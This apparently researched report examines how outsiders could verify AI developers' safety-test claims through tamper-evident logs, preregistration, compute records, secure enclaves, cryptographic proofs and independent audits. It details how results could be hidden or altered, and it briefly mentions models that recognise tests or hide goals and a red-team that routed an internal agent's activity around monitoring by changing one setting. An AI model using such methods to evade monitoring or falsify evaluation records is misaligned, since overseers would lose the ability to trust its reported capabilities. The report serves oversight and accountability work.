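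Companies in the pilot could also withdraw without METR telling the public. Suppose ten developers joined such an exercise and three had serious problems, but two of those three withdrew. Readers would see serious problems at one developer in eight, when the true figure was three in ten. METR named four participants, but readers cannot tell whether any others started and left. Announcing the participants at the start would be a simple remedy.

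Developers can refuse the whole procedure, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reasons to refuse. An evaluator that pushes too hard may lose access to the next model, while the developer can usually release that model without a review. Formal audits and legal duties could reduce this imbalance. After METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggested that legislators should want to see the full report.

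In the meantime, developers could publish their own answers to assurance checklists, with secrets removed. METR could not publish the answers Anthropic gave in 2025, so few people could have noticed a mistake in them. If a developer publicly confirmed that its safety report included every attempt at a test, any current or former employee who remembered 60 unreported attempts would know the statement was false.

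## Keeping evaluation logs that an outsider can rely on

When a developer confirms on a checklist that its safety report includes every attempt, an evaluator would naturally check that answer against the evaluation log, a record of each test run. But the people who ran the test usually hold the log, and they could edit it or leave runs out.

### What the log of one run should contain

Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, writes a log automatically for every test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the fields, which cover most of what a checker would want:

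| What a checker needs | What Inspect records | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name, and any attempt in which another model took over | A fingerprint of the weights |
| Date | Start and finish times of the run and of each attempt | Proof that the computer's clock was right |
| Harness version | An identifier for the code, the versions of its software packages, and a flag for unsaved changes | The unsaved changes themselves |
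| Prompts and settings | The full conversation, the model's settings, and changes made during the run | Most of the raw requests to the model, unless staff switch this on |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and which limit ended an attempt | Hours of staff work |
| Results | Outputs, scores, errors and retries | All of these for single attempts, if staff switch off detailed logging |
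| Who ran it | The author of any later edit | The person who started the run |

The log also has a free-form field where staff can add the fingerprint and the name of the person who started the run. The flag for unsaved changes is worth checking first, because the identifier doesn't fully describe the code if someone changed it without saving a new version.

Inspect writes a log even when a test crashes or someone stops it, and a retry creates a new file without overwriting the old one, so abandoned runs leave a record unless someone deletes the files. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the logs of any AI model that graded the answers, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final. Staff should choose the label before the run starts. Otherwise, the careless developer in the invented example could relabel its 60 unwelcome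 attempts as debugging.

### Registering the plan before the test

A log shows what staff did but not what they had planned to do. A developer can show the plan by preregistering the test, which means recording the plan with someone else before collecting any results.

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated an experiment on whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown, as people's often do. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher without a plan could therefore have reported almost any conclusion by choosing the right combination.

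Researchers who fill in Vaccaro's template give the exact model version, full prompts, settings, limits and rules for handling refusals. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since they could otherwise experiment freely and register only the version that worked. For a dangerous capability evaluation, the plan should also give the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous.

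A registered plan can still let staff adapt their prompts to each model, which good elicitation requires. Vaccaro suggests registering the plan in stages, with rules for what happens after each one. For example, a developer could commit to two weeks of work on practice tasks, then freeze the prompts and harness before running the final test.

A developer could even register its evaluation plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its protocol and its rules for which future models would qualify on March 25, 2026. The researchers tested the six qualifying models released afterwards, so they could not have adjusted the protocol to suit those models' results.

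Another objection, which Vaccaro attributes to the economist John Horton and colleagues, is that preregistration has little value when anyone can repeat an experiment for a dollar. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to try many versions and report only one. The objection is even weaker for safety tests, since outsiders can't repeat a test on a helpful-only model they can't access.

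If the plan is too sensitive to publish, the developer can publish its hash, the same kind of fingerprint that can identify a model's weights. When the developer later shows the plan to an evaluator, the evaluator can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

The file needs to include a long random string. Without one, someone could guess a short plan by hashing every likely version until one matched the published hash. The developer also needs to number its plans and eventually account for all of them. Otherwise, it could publish the hashes of ten plans with different danger thresholds and later reveal only the convenient one.

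### Chaining the entries and storing a copy elsewhere

When someone edits a score with Inspect's score-editing function, the log keeps the original score, the editor's name and any reason given. This helps honest staff track corrections, but UK AISI's *Log Files* also explains how to change a log and write it back to the same file, so anyone with access to the file could remove that history.

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, describe a way to make such changes detectable. Adapted to a safety test, it would work like this:

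1. The team registers its plan and puts the plan's hash in the first entry.
2. The software adds an entry before it sends each request to the model and another when the response arrives, so a request that staff abandon still leaves a trace.
3. The software hashes each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If $e_i$ is entry number $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, the new hash is $h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$.
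4. Every few minutes, the software sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the team.
5. When the test ends, the team closes the log and sends a full copy outside, encrypted if necessary.
6. A checker recomputes every hash and compares the results with those held outside.

If an engineer changes entry 57 from a success to a failure, the entry's hash changes and no longer matches the one used in entry 58, so the checker can see where the chain breaks. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tested software of this kind and found that it detected every change in 2,000 trials, as the method should guarantee.

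However, an engineer who controls the whole log can change entry 57 and recompute every later hash in a few seconds. The new chain will be internally consistent, so only hashes held outside will reveal the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside timestamping services or a ledger run by a neutral party for this purpose. Recomputing the chain won't reveal entries cut from the end, although they write that it would reveal missing entries. If the last 60 entries are removed from a log of 260 attempts, the remaining 200 still form a valid chain, and nobody can detect the cut unless someone else knows how many attempts there were.

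Ojewale and colleagues want the same log to include human decisions, such as approvals and exceptions to normal rules. If the careless developer had to log the exclusion as "excluded 60 attempts, suspected scoring fault", with a name and date, a checker would know whom to ask about it.

A hash chain protects an entry only after someone has written it, so false entries can still form a valid chain. Tying an entry to the computation itself requires secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. Even a good log doesn't make the test reliable. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two preregistered studies in which the researchers hashed every request and response and sealed the files after each run. The records had no software defects, but both studies failed the reliability thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

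### Checking 60 entries against independent copies

If an outsider received the hashes while the test was running, a computer can check the whole log in minutes. If not, a checker can compare entries with copies that someone else holds, such as the responses stored by the team that runs the company's models. Retrieving and reading those copies may take time, so checking a random sample can make sense.

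If 5% of a large log's entries differ from the independent copies, the chance that 60 random checks find at least one is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

If only 1% of the entries differ, the same 60 checks would find one about 45% of the time, and the checker would need about 300 checks to reach 95%.

A few entries can decide the result of a safety test. Suppose the careless developer had logged all 260 attempts but changed the three successes to failures. A checker who examined 60 attempts at random would have only a 55% chance of finding at least one of the three, and would have to examine 164 to reach 95%. It is better to check every entry in a log this small. For a larger log, the checker should look at every edited score, error and excluded attempt, then take a random sample of the rest.

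Even a perfect match between the log and the copies says nothing about runs that nobody logged.

### Finding unlogged runs in computing and billing records

Running a large model creates records that the safety team doesn't produce. The software that allocates a company's processors usually records who started each job, when, and how many processors it used. The system that serves the model may count tokens for each account, and a cloud provider sends a bill. A checker can compare these totals with the evaluation logs.

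Suppose each attempt in the invented example used about 5 million tokens. The developer hands over logs of 200 attempts, which add up to 1 billion tokens, but the serving system recorded 1.3 billion for the team's accounts over the same two weeks. The 300 million tokens unaccounted for would be enough for 60 more attempts. The team might also have used them for debugging or ordinary office work, so the checker should ask for an explanation before concluding that anyone hid results.

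An identifier for each request allows a more precise check. The Inspect framework records these identifiers for several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, except when it sends requests in batches. If the serving system has records of thousands of requests from the test period that appear in no evaluation log, the checker can ask to see some of them. A developer that runs its own models could assign and store identifiers too.

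The method works best for tests that use a lot of computing power. Fifty short questions about virology could easily go unnoticed in a day's normal use, and so could a test that someone ran from a colleague's account. The developer also controls most of these records, but to hide a large batch of runs, its safety team would need help from the people who manage the computers, and perhaps from the finance department.

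### How laboratory studies and clinical trials handle the same problem

In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found serious problems at laboratories that tested the safety of products on animals, including fabricated data at a large company called Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. In 1978 it issued rules on good laboratory practice, several of which would suit AI evaluations:

| Rule for laboratory studies | Equivalent for an AI evaluation |
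|---|---|
| The laboratory approves a written protocol before the study, and documents and explains any change | A registered test plan |
| Anyone who corrects an entry leaves the original readable and adds a reason, date and signature | An edit history that staff can't erase |
| A quality assurance unit, separate from the study's staff, inspects the work and keeps a master schedule of all studies | Internal auditors with a list of all test runs |
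| The FDA can inspect the laboratory, and disregards a study if the laboratory refuses | An outside body that gives no weight to results it can't inspect |

The master schedule is probably the most useful idea for AI developers, because a laboratory can't quietly drop a study that is already on a list held by another department. An AI developer could require staff to enter each planned run on a central list before they get access to an unreleased model.

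These rules mainly protect the records. They do much less to show whether a study tested the danger well, since a badly designed study can follow all of them.

Public registration is the main safeguard against selective reporting in clinical trials. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and leading medical journals began requiring registration in 2005. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 did. One would expect this drop if registration had stopped researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. But ordinary medical treatment and other things also changed over the same period,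 so the comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to registration.

Vaccaro cites several studies showing that preregistered research in psychology and related fields tends to report smaller effects and more null results. This fits with less selective reporting, although researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful anyway.

Registration doesn't work by itself. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, 2009) found that fewer than half of 323 published trials had been adequately registered. Of the 147 that had been, 31% reported a different main outcome from the one registered. The registry made these changes detectable, but somebody still had to compare each registration with the published paper. A developer that registers its test plans should therefore publish them beside the results and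 list every difference.

Drug companies want their trials to find an effect, while AI developers are tempted to find no dangerous capabilities in their models. If registration reduced selective reporting of safety tests, published results should therefore show more evidence of dangerous capabilities.

### What internal auditors would examine

Large companies in other industries often have an internal audit department, which examines how well the company manages its risks and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose one for AI developers. They list evidence that auditors could request and a check for each item, including these:

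| Evidence | What the auditor would check |
|---|---|
| Saved checkpoints | Whether the tested version matches the released one |
| History of changes to training code and settings | Whether anyone made unauthorised or undocumented changes |
| Unedited reports of attempts at misuse | How serious the successes were, and whether staff fixed the cause |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Whether elicitation was rigorous and the results accurate |
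| Minutes of board and risk committee meetings | Whether a release went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns |

Internal auditors would also be a natural choice to hold the outside copy of the logs and compare it with the computing records. They already work within the company's security system, so the developer would have less reason to withhold material from them.

Auditors would not have time to examine every test before a release. In Gomez and colleagues' sample plan, auditing the cybersecurity evaluations alone takes 100 days, while major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. Auditors could instead check once or twice a year whether the logging system works and make unannounced checks on individual tests.

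The auditors' independence is another issue. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may see an in-house audit as the company checking its own work, and that the company would have to give fully outsourced auditors more sensitive material. They consider an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists the most flexible arrangement. This seems sensible, but the findings normally go to management and the board. Unless the company publishes them, an internal audit gives the public little reason to trust the company's safety report.

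### Cost, hazardous content and informal testing

Protecting a log takes very little computing time. Nakrani's software takes tens of microseconds per entry, so at 50 microseconds, a million entries would add less than a minute to a test. Storage is a bigger burden, because a single Inspect log can take up several gigabytes. UK AISI reports that newer versions of Inspect have made typical logs of AI agent tests about ten times smaller.

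Staff time is the larger expense. *Reproducibility* (2025), which recommends preregistration for AI research, cites evidence that it can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers generally still recommend it. A developer can limit the extra work by preparing full plans only for tests that a release depends on and having software log everything else automatically.

A more serious objection is that logs can contain hazardous content. The log of a helpful-only model answering questions about biological weapons may be more dangerous than any published report, and each extra copy makes theft more likely. The outside party can instead hold only hashes of the entries, provided each entry includes a random string so that nobody can work out short answers by guessing. Auditors can then read the entries themselves in what Gomez and colleagues call a clean room, on a monitored computer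 with no outside network access and no way to copy text. Hashes can't restore a log the developer has deleted, but an encrypted copy can if a third party holds the key.

The hardest problem is that staff may start testing informally to avoid creating records. An engineer could try the dangerous task in an ordinary chat window, see that the model does well, and choose a weaker set-up for the official test. Strict logging could encourage this if staff fear that every failed experiment or careless comment will be used against them. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie about their earlier attempts, but argues that a dated record makes lying riskier.

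A developer can make informal testing harder to hide by having the system that serves unreleased models log every request, whichever program sent it. Staff could then use the model without leaving a record only by copying its weights. The developer can also make exploration less of a burden by letting staff experiment without a plan or a written report, much as the FDA's rules exempt basic exploratory studies. But anyone who sees a dangerous ability in an informal test should have to report it.

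## Proving an evaluation run with secure hardware or cryptography

An unaltered log can still contain false entries, so the computer running the test has to produce evidence the developer can't fake. Secure hardware can sign a statement of which software ran, and cryptographic proofs let a checker confirm the arithmetic behind a result.

### How an enclave vouches for a test

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that encrypts its own memory, so the computer's owner normally can't see or change what happens inside. When an enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software loaded into it and signs that hash with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The signed hash is a technical form of attestation. A checker can verify the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

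Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety benchmarks in enclaves when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

1. The auditor writes the test code and questions, and agrees them with a regulator.
2. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key, and signs a statement linking the key to that software. The developer and the auditor both check the statement.
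3. The developer encrypts the model's weights with the key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test, so neither sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It computes hashes of the model and the test, signs a statement tying them to the score, and publishes the statement in a public register.
6. When customers later use the model, another enclave checks that its hash matches the register. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

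A member of the public can rebuild the enclave's software from its published source, verify the signatures, and confirm that the model answering their questions is the one that got the score. They can't read the weights or a confidential test, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator about whether the test was sensible. The careless developer in the invented example could run its early checkpoint and single prompt in an enclave and get a valid attestation of 200 failures.

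### What the Llama prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising articles, and responses to toxic messages. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU) and little memory, so they first compressed the model to four bits per weight.

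| | Enclave | Ordinary GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct on general knowledge | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave, and using the enclave roughly doubled that cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

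The drop from 58.9% to 51.4% is a more serious problem for a dangerous capability evaluation. The GPU ran the model at higher precision and with a different context size, so the enclave was not the cause. The design lets an enclave attest that it made the compressed model from the original, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. The full model might succeed at a dangerous task that the compressed model fails.

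The single score also hides how the failed attempts ended, unless the auditor writes test code that counts refusals, crashes and exhausted budgets too.

### Trust in the chip maker

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that an attestation moves trust to the chip maker's signing keys and low-level software, and to the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory activity. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves, including ways to interfere with the processor or make it look for data in the wrong place. Manufacturers can fix many of these, and checkers can then reject attestations from vulnerable software versions. But results signed before a flaw was discovered become harder to trust.

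Physical access is a particular concern because a developer testing its own model may also own the machine. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 chips. Running the test in an independent data centre would make such attacks much harder for the developer.

Repeating the test on hardware from two manufacturers would also help, because anyone faking the result would have to defeat the security of both. Schnabl and colleagues note that this increases the risk of a leak, since a flaw in either enclave could expose the model or the questions. Hardware-based proof is weakest when a developer designs its own chips, because the developer would then be vouching for the hardware used to check its own claims.

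Most developers would find it far harder to secretly defeat an enclave than to edit a log or leave out a batch of results. Having to trust the chip maker seems acceptable for ordinary safety reports, but it may not be for an agreement between rival governments, which might suspect each other's manufacturers.

### Checking part of a run afterwards

Large models often don't fit inside an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that avoids this problem by running the model on ordinary hardware and checking selected parts later. They designed it for customers who pay a cloud company to train or run a model, but a developer could use it for evaluations.

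AFTUNE divides the model's layers into blocks. As the model runs, the company stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer chooses which blocks to check only after receiving the hashes, so the company can't predict which ones it needs to compute honestly. An enclave then recomputes only those blocks and compares the results with the stored numbers, without revealing the weights to the customer.

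This recording added 11–36% to training time in fine-tuning tests on language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Checking one block took between 21 seconds and about two minutes. For comparison, training a small vision model entirely inside an enclave took 31 times as long as normal.

Spot checks are good at catching large substitutions but often miss small ones. If 10% of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten at random finds at least one false block about 65% of the time. A developer that secretly ran a weaker model throughout the test would almost certainly get caught. But if it falsified only three of 260 equally long attempts, ten checks would find a false block only about 11% of the time, even if every block in those three attempts were false.

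Rounding also makes checking harder, because different computers give slightly different answers to the same calculation and the checker has to allow some error. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this allowance could hide deliberate changes to a model's output. They recommend at least 32-bit precision when checking outputs, which would make a test more expensive.

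AFTUNE could also help with helpful-only models, which a fingerprint can't link to the released model. A developer could commit to the released weights and the training data, then let an auditor check samples of the training. This would be good evidence that one model came from the other, but it wouldn't show whether the training had weakened the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a computation is correct without seeing its private inputs. Its security depends on mathematics, so the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker. The developer turns the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers in them. The proof then reduces these equations to a few checks of polynomials at random points. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false calculation is extremely unlikely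 to pass.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that most closely matches a safety evaluation. The auditor first decides how to score the model, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after both steps, so the developer can't train the model to do well on it. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score.

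The proof keeps the model's weights and internal calculations secret, but not its architecture, the test text or the score. Anyone checking the proof needs the test text, which would be a problem for questions about biological weapons. The enclave design can keep those questions confidential.

The system scores a given piece of text by the probability the model assigns to it. This could work for multiple-choice questions, but not directly for a test in which the model has to write an attack and run it. Liang and colleagues also warn that proving a score doesn't guarantee safety more broadly.

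For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds for 512 tokens, or about a page of text. At that rate, 500 questions of that length would take about 18 hours on one GPU. Checking each proof takes less than half a second. The proving time is a sum of separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, not the time for a complete proof of a real evaluation.

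Other systems prove individual responses from larger models, and a developer could in principle combine such proofs to support a test score. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one of them and compares it with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic:

| System | Largest model proved | Longest text per proof | Speed on one GPU | Hides weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds for the longest text | No |
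| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts | Yes |

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as a way for customers to confirm which model answered them. FlashProve's code is public, and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70–95 times.

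According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice question if the model answers immediately with a letter, but not if it writes out long reasoning first. Sable checks every token of a reply, including any random choices made in picking them. But it suits only models with public weights, because about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

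Solberg's system and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the proofs can't easily handle the arithmetic models normally use. For one model, Solberg's version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Such small differences rarely matter unless a score is close to a danger threshold. The developer can publish the original model's score beside the proved one.

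### Cheaper proofs and the cheats they miss

Song tries to avoid whole-number versions of models by recording the model as it normally runs and proving random samples of its calculations. The method is designed to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model to save money. Under the default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every response without failing the check. Lowering that limit to 10% would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

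A developer that wanted to hide a dangerous ability would not need to save computing power, so it could run the right model in full and then change a few tokens to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from what the system is guaranteed to catch. A spot-checking method for safety tests would therefore need to check every token that affects the score, but could sample the rest of the calculation.

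*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also saves time by checking only some of the values inside a network. The method generates proofs in milliseconds, whereas an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for one response from a model with 7 billion parameters. But the faster proof reveals some of the model's weights.

### Long tasks with tools

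An agent test, in which the model uses tools over many steps, is much harder to prove than a set of questions. At the speed of the Llama prototype, one attempt of 5 million tokens in the invented example would take about a month and cost $290. Enclaves on GPUs would be much faster, but the largest models need several GPUs, which enclaves could not combine when Schnabl and colleagues wrote.

Cryptographic proofs are further from handling such tasks. Sable's longest text was 16,384 tokens, while AISI has used budgets of 100 million tokens in its hacking tests. Proving an attempt in thousands of short pieces wouldn't solve this, because each step may depend on a long history of earlier steps.

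Spot checks would suit long tasks better, although they would need a lot of storage. Recording 5 million tokens from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take roughly 700 gigabytes by Jin and colleagues' formula, assuming blocks of four layers and 32-bit precision. The developer could store less and recompute the missing parts during an audit.

The tools a model uses during an evaluation also need checking. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only the model's own calculations, so a dishonest provider could still invent the results of tool calls. In a safety test, a broken debugger that returned nothing could make a capable model fail, even though every token came from that model. Song's system covers tool calls but doesn't prove that the tools gave true results.

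If the tools and the target program run inside an enclave, its attestation can cover their code as well as the harness. A test that uses live websites or other outside services would need separate evidence that those services worked properly.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Both kinds of proof can show that a given model produced a given score under given code. This table compares that with the process claims a reader may want to check:

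| Process claim | What a technical proof can show | What else a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| This model got this score on this test | The whole claim, if the method can handle the test | Someone trusted to read the test code |
| The developer made 200 attempts | That this run contained 200 attempts | A count of all runs |
| The developer discarded no other runs | Nothing by itself | Registered plans and computing records, or an auditor who controls the test |
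| Elicitation was good | Which prompts, tools and budget the test used | Experts to judge them, and scores at several budgets |
| Staff spent two weeks on elicitation | Nothing | Interviews and dated records |
| The tested model is the deployed one | The identity of the tested model | A second proof from the system that serves customers |

An auditor can make discarded runs easier to detect by keeping the questions secret. In the enclave design, the auditor uploads the test to a fresh enclave for each run, so it can count how many runs began. If five runs started and the register contains four results, the developer has to explain the missing one. The count matters because a developer that controlled the machine could try to stop a run before its result became public, and Schnabl and colleagues don't try to protect against someone blocking the enclave's communications. The developer could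 still practise beforehand on similar questions of its own without the auditor seeing.

Experts still have to judge the quality of the elicitation. The auditor could bring its own harness or have specialists inspect the developer's, and the enclave would then show that the test used the approved version.

Enclaves could also help outsiders test models that hide a goal during tests, by letting them examine a model's internal activity without receiving its weights. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple classifiers trained on this activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers rarely get the access these classifiers require. With an enclave, an auditor could include a classifier in the test code and receive only its results. The classifier might work less well on a model that deceives in unfamiliar ways.

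To show that the tested model is the deployed one, the developer needs evidence from the system that serves customers. The enclave design provides this if the developer also serves the model from enclaves. Otherwise, an auditor could choose a random sample of responses that customers have already received, and the developer could prove that the tested model produced them. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a workshop, proving which model version is running is feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers may want this proof for themselves, since it could also reveal whether an employee or an attacker had tampered with the model.

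## Commissioning an independent audit

An independent auditor can compare the logs, proofs and interviews with what the developer published, which few readers of a safety report can do themselves. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of an AI developer as rigorous outside verification of its safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

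An independent audit differs from an outside test of the model. SecureBio tested four versions of GPT-6 Astra and produced new scores for the model. An auditor of OpenAI's own biology tests would have examined how OpenAI got its scores, by reading the logs, counting the runs and talking to staff.

The same organisations often both produce evidence and analyse a company's evidence. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a LessWrong post, calls it odd that papers on auditing treat these as one job, since they probably require different skills. It also predicts that when the risks are greatest, outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. If that is right, someone has to check that the companies report those facts accurately, and a team that is excellent at attacking models may not be the best choice.

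### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, the auditor takes less of what the company says on trust. The last column of this table shows how the levels apply to process claims. The costs are Brundage and colleagues' estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | Process claims it could settle |
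|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, written statements, interviews with key staff | Very few, though the auditor may notice glaring contradictions |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Versions, prompts, numbers of runs and selective reporting, for the tests the auditor samples |
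| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models, authority to examine any system or decision, continuous access to safety-related messages | Nearly all, unless the company is running a very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, secure hardware, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Nearly all, even if the company is trying hard to deceive the auditors |

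The careless developer in the invented example would probably pass an AAL-1 audit. The auditor would ask for a written statement about the test, and the developer would repeat that the model failed in all 200 attempts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level accept company statements largely at face value and can't detect gaps between the documents and what staff did.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, and Brundage and colleagues expect them to be able to detect cherry-picked results. The computing records would show more use than 200 attempts could explain, and a sample of the logs might include some of the missing 60. But AAL-2 auditors assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The auditor should therefore choose which logs to examine, because the developer could leave out unfavorable ones.

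AAL-2 auditors would also repeat a sample of the developer's tests to check whether staff had conducted them as described. A matching score alone wouldn't confirm this, so the auditors would need the original logs too.

AAL-3 and AAL-4, the two highest levels, were not feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. AAL-4 would suit a treaty between rival governments because it should reveal even fairly small hidden jobs on a company's computers. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For anyone who wants to check process claims, AAL-2 is the lowest level worth paying for.

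### Access levels for European evaluations

The European Union's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but doesn't specify what this means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three access levels to fill the gap:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
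|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal values, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal values, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

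They believe these levels match the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change over time.

Although the names are similar, an access level describes what an evaluator receives, while an assurance level describes how far others can rely on the conclusion. White-box access helps evaluators test a model, and Apollo Research argues that they need it now that models can recognise tests. But an evaluator could inspect every weight in the invented developer's model without learning about the 60 missing attempts.

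For process claims, the information column matters more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues include internal evaluation results and methods in it, which would help an evaluator spot contradictions. But a summary of those results is still the developer's own account, so an auditor should also ask for the raw logs.

Time is often the tightest limit. Before a model's release, outside evaluators may get more than 20 working days with it, less than a week, or no access at all. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is hardly enough to test a model properly, let alone audit the developer's tests.

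### Deciding what the auditor may examine

Suppose an insurer commissions an audit of the invented developer. If the insurer contracts for an assessment of "the model's cybersecurity risk", the auditor can run its own tests and never open the developer's logs. The insurer would do better to ask whether the safety report describes the hacking test accurately and completely. The auditor should also be free to widen the scope if something unexpected turns up. Brundage and colleagues warn that if the scope is narrow, a company can formally meet a commitment while critical risks go unexamined.

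The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, has published a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1 that could serve as a starting point for the contract. As Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues quote it, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This wording concerns the system, so a developer could satisfy it without showing the evaluator any record of its own tests. A contract for an audit of conduct should therefore name the evaluation logs, the checkpoints, the history of the test software, the computing records and the staff who did the work.

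Some developers have begun to offer much deeper access, as Anthropic has with METR. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls such arrangements embedded assessments. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting them.

Two early assessments suggest what this access can achieve and where it can fall short. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting was enough to route an agent's activity around the monitoring. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the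 relevant infrastructure data, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Embedded evaluators won't necessarily check how a developer conducted its safety tests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want them to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, security controls and model alignment. Their paper excludes pre-release tests of the final model because evaluators can usually run those through an interface. However, evaluators need the developer's records to check tests the developer ran itself. The paper does list a developer's evaluation results from different stages of training among the records evaluators could examine. Anyone who wants the developer's release tests examined in the same way should write this into the agreement.

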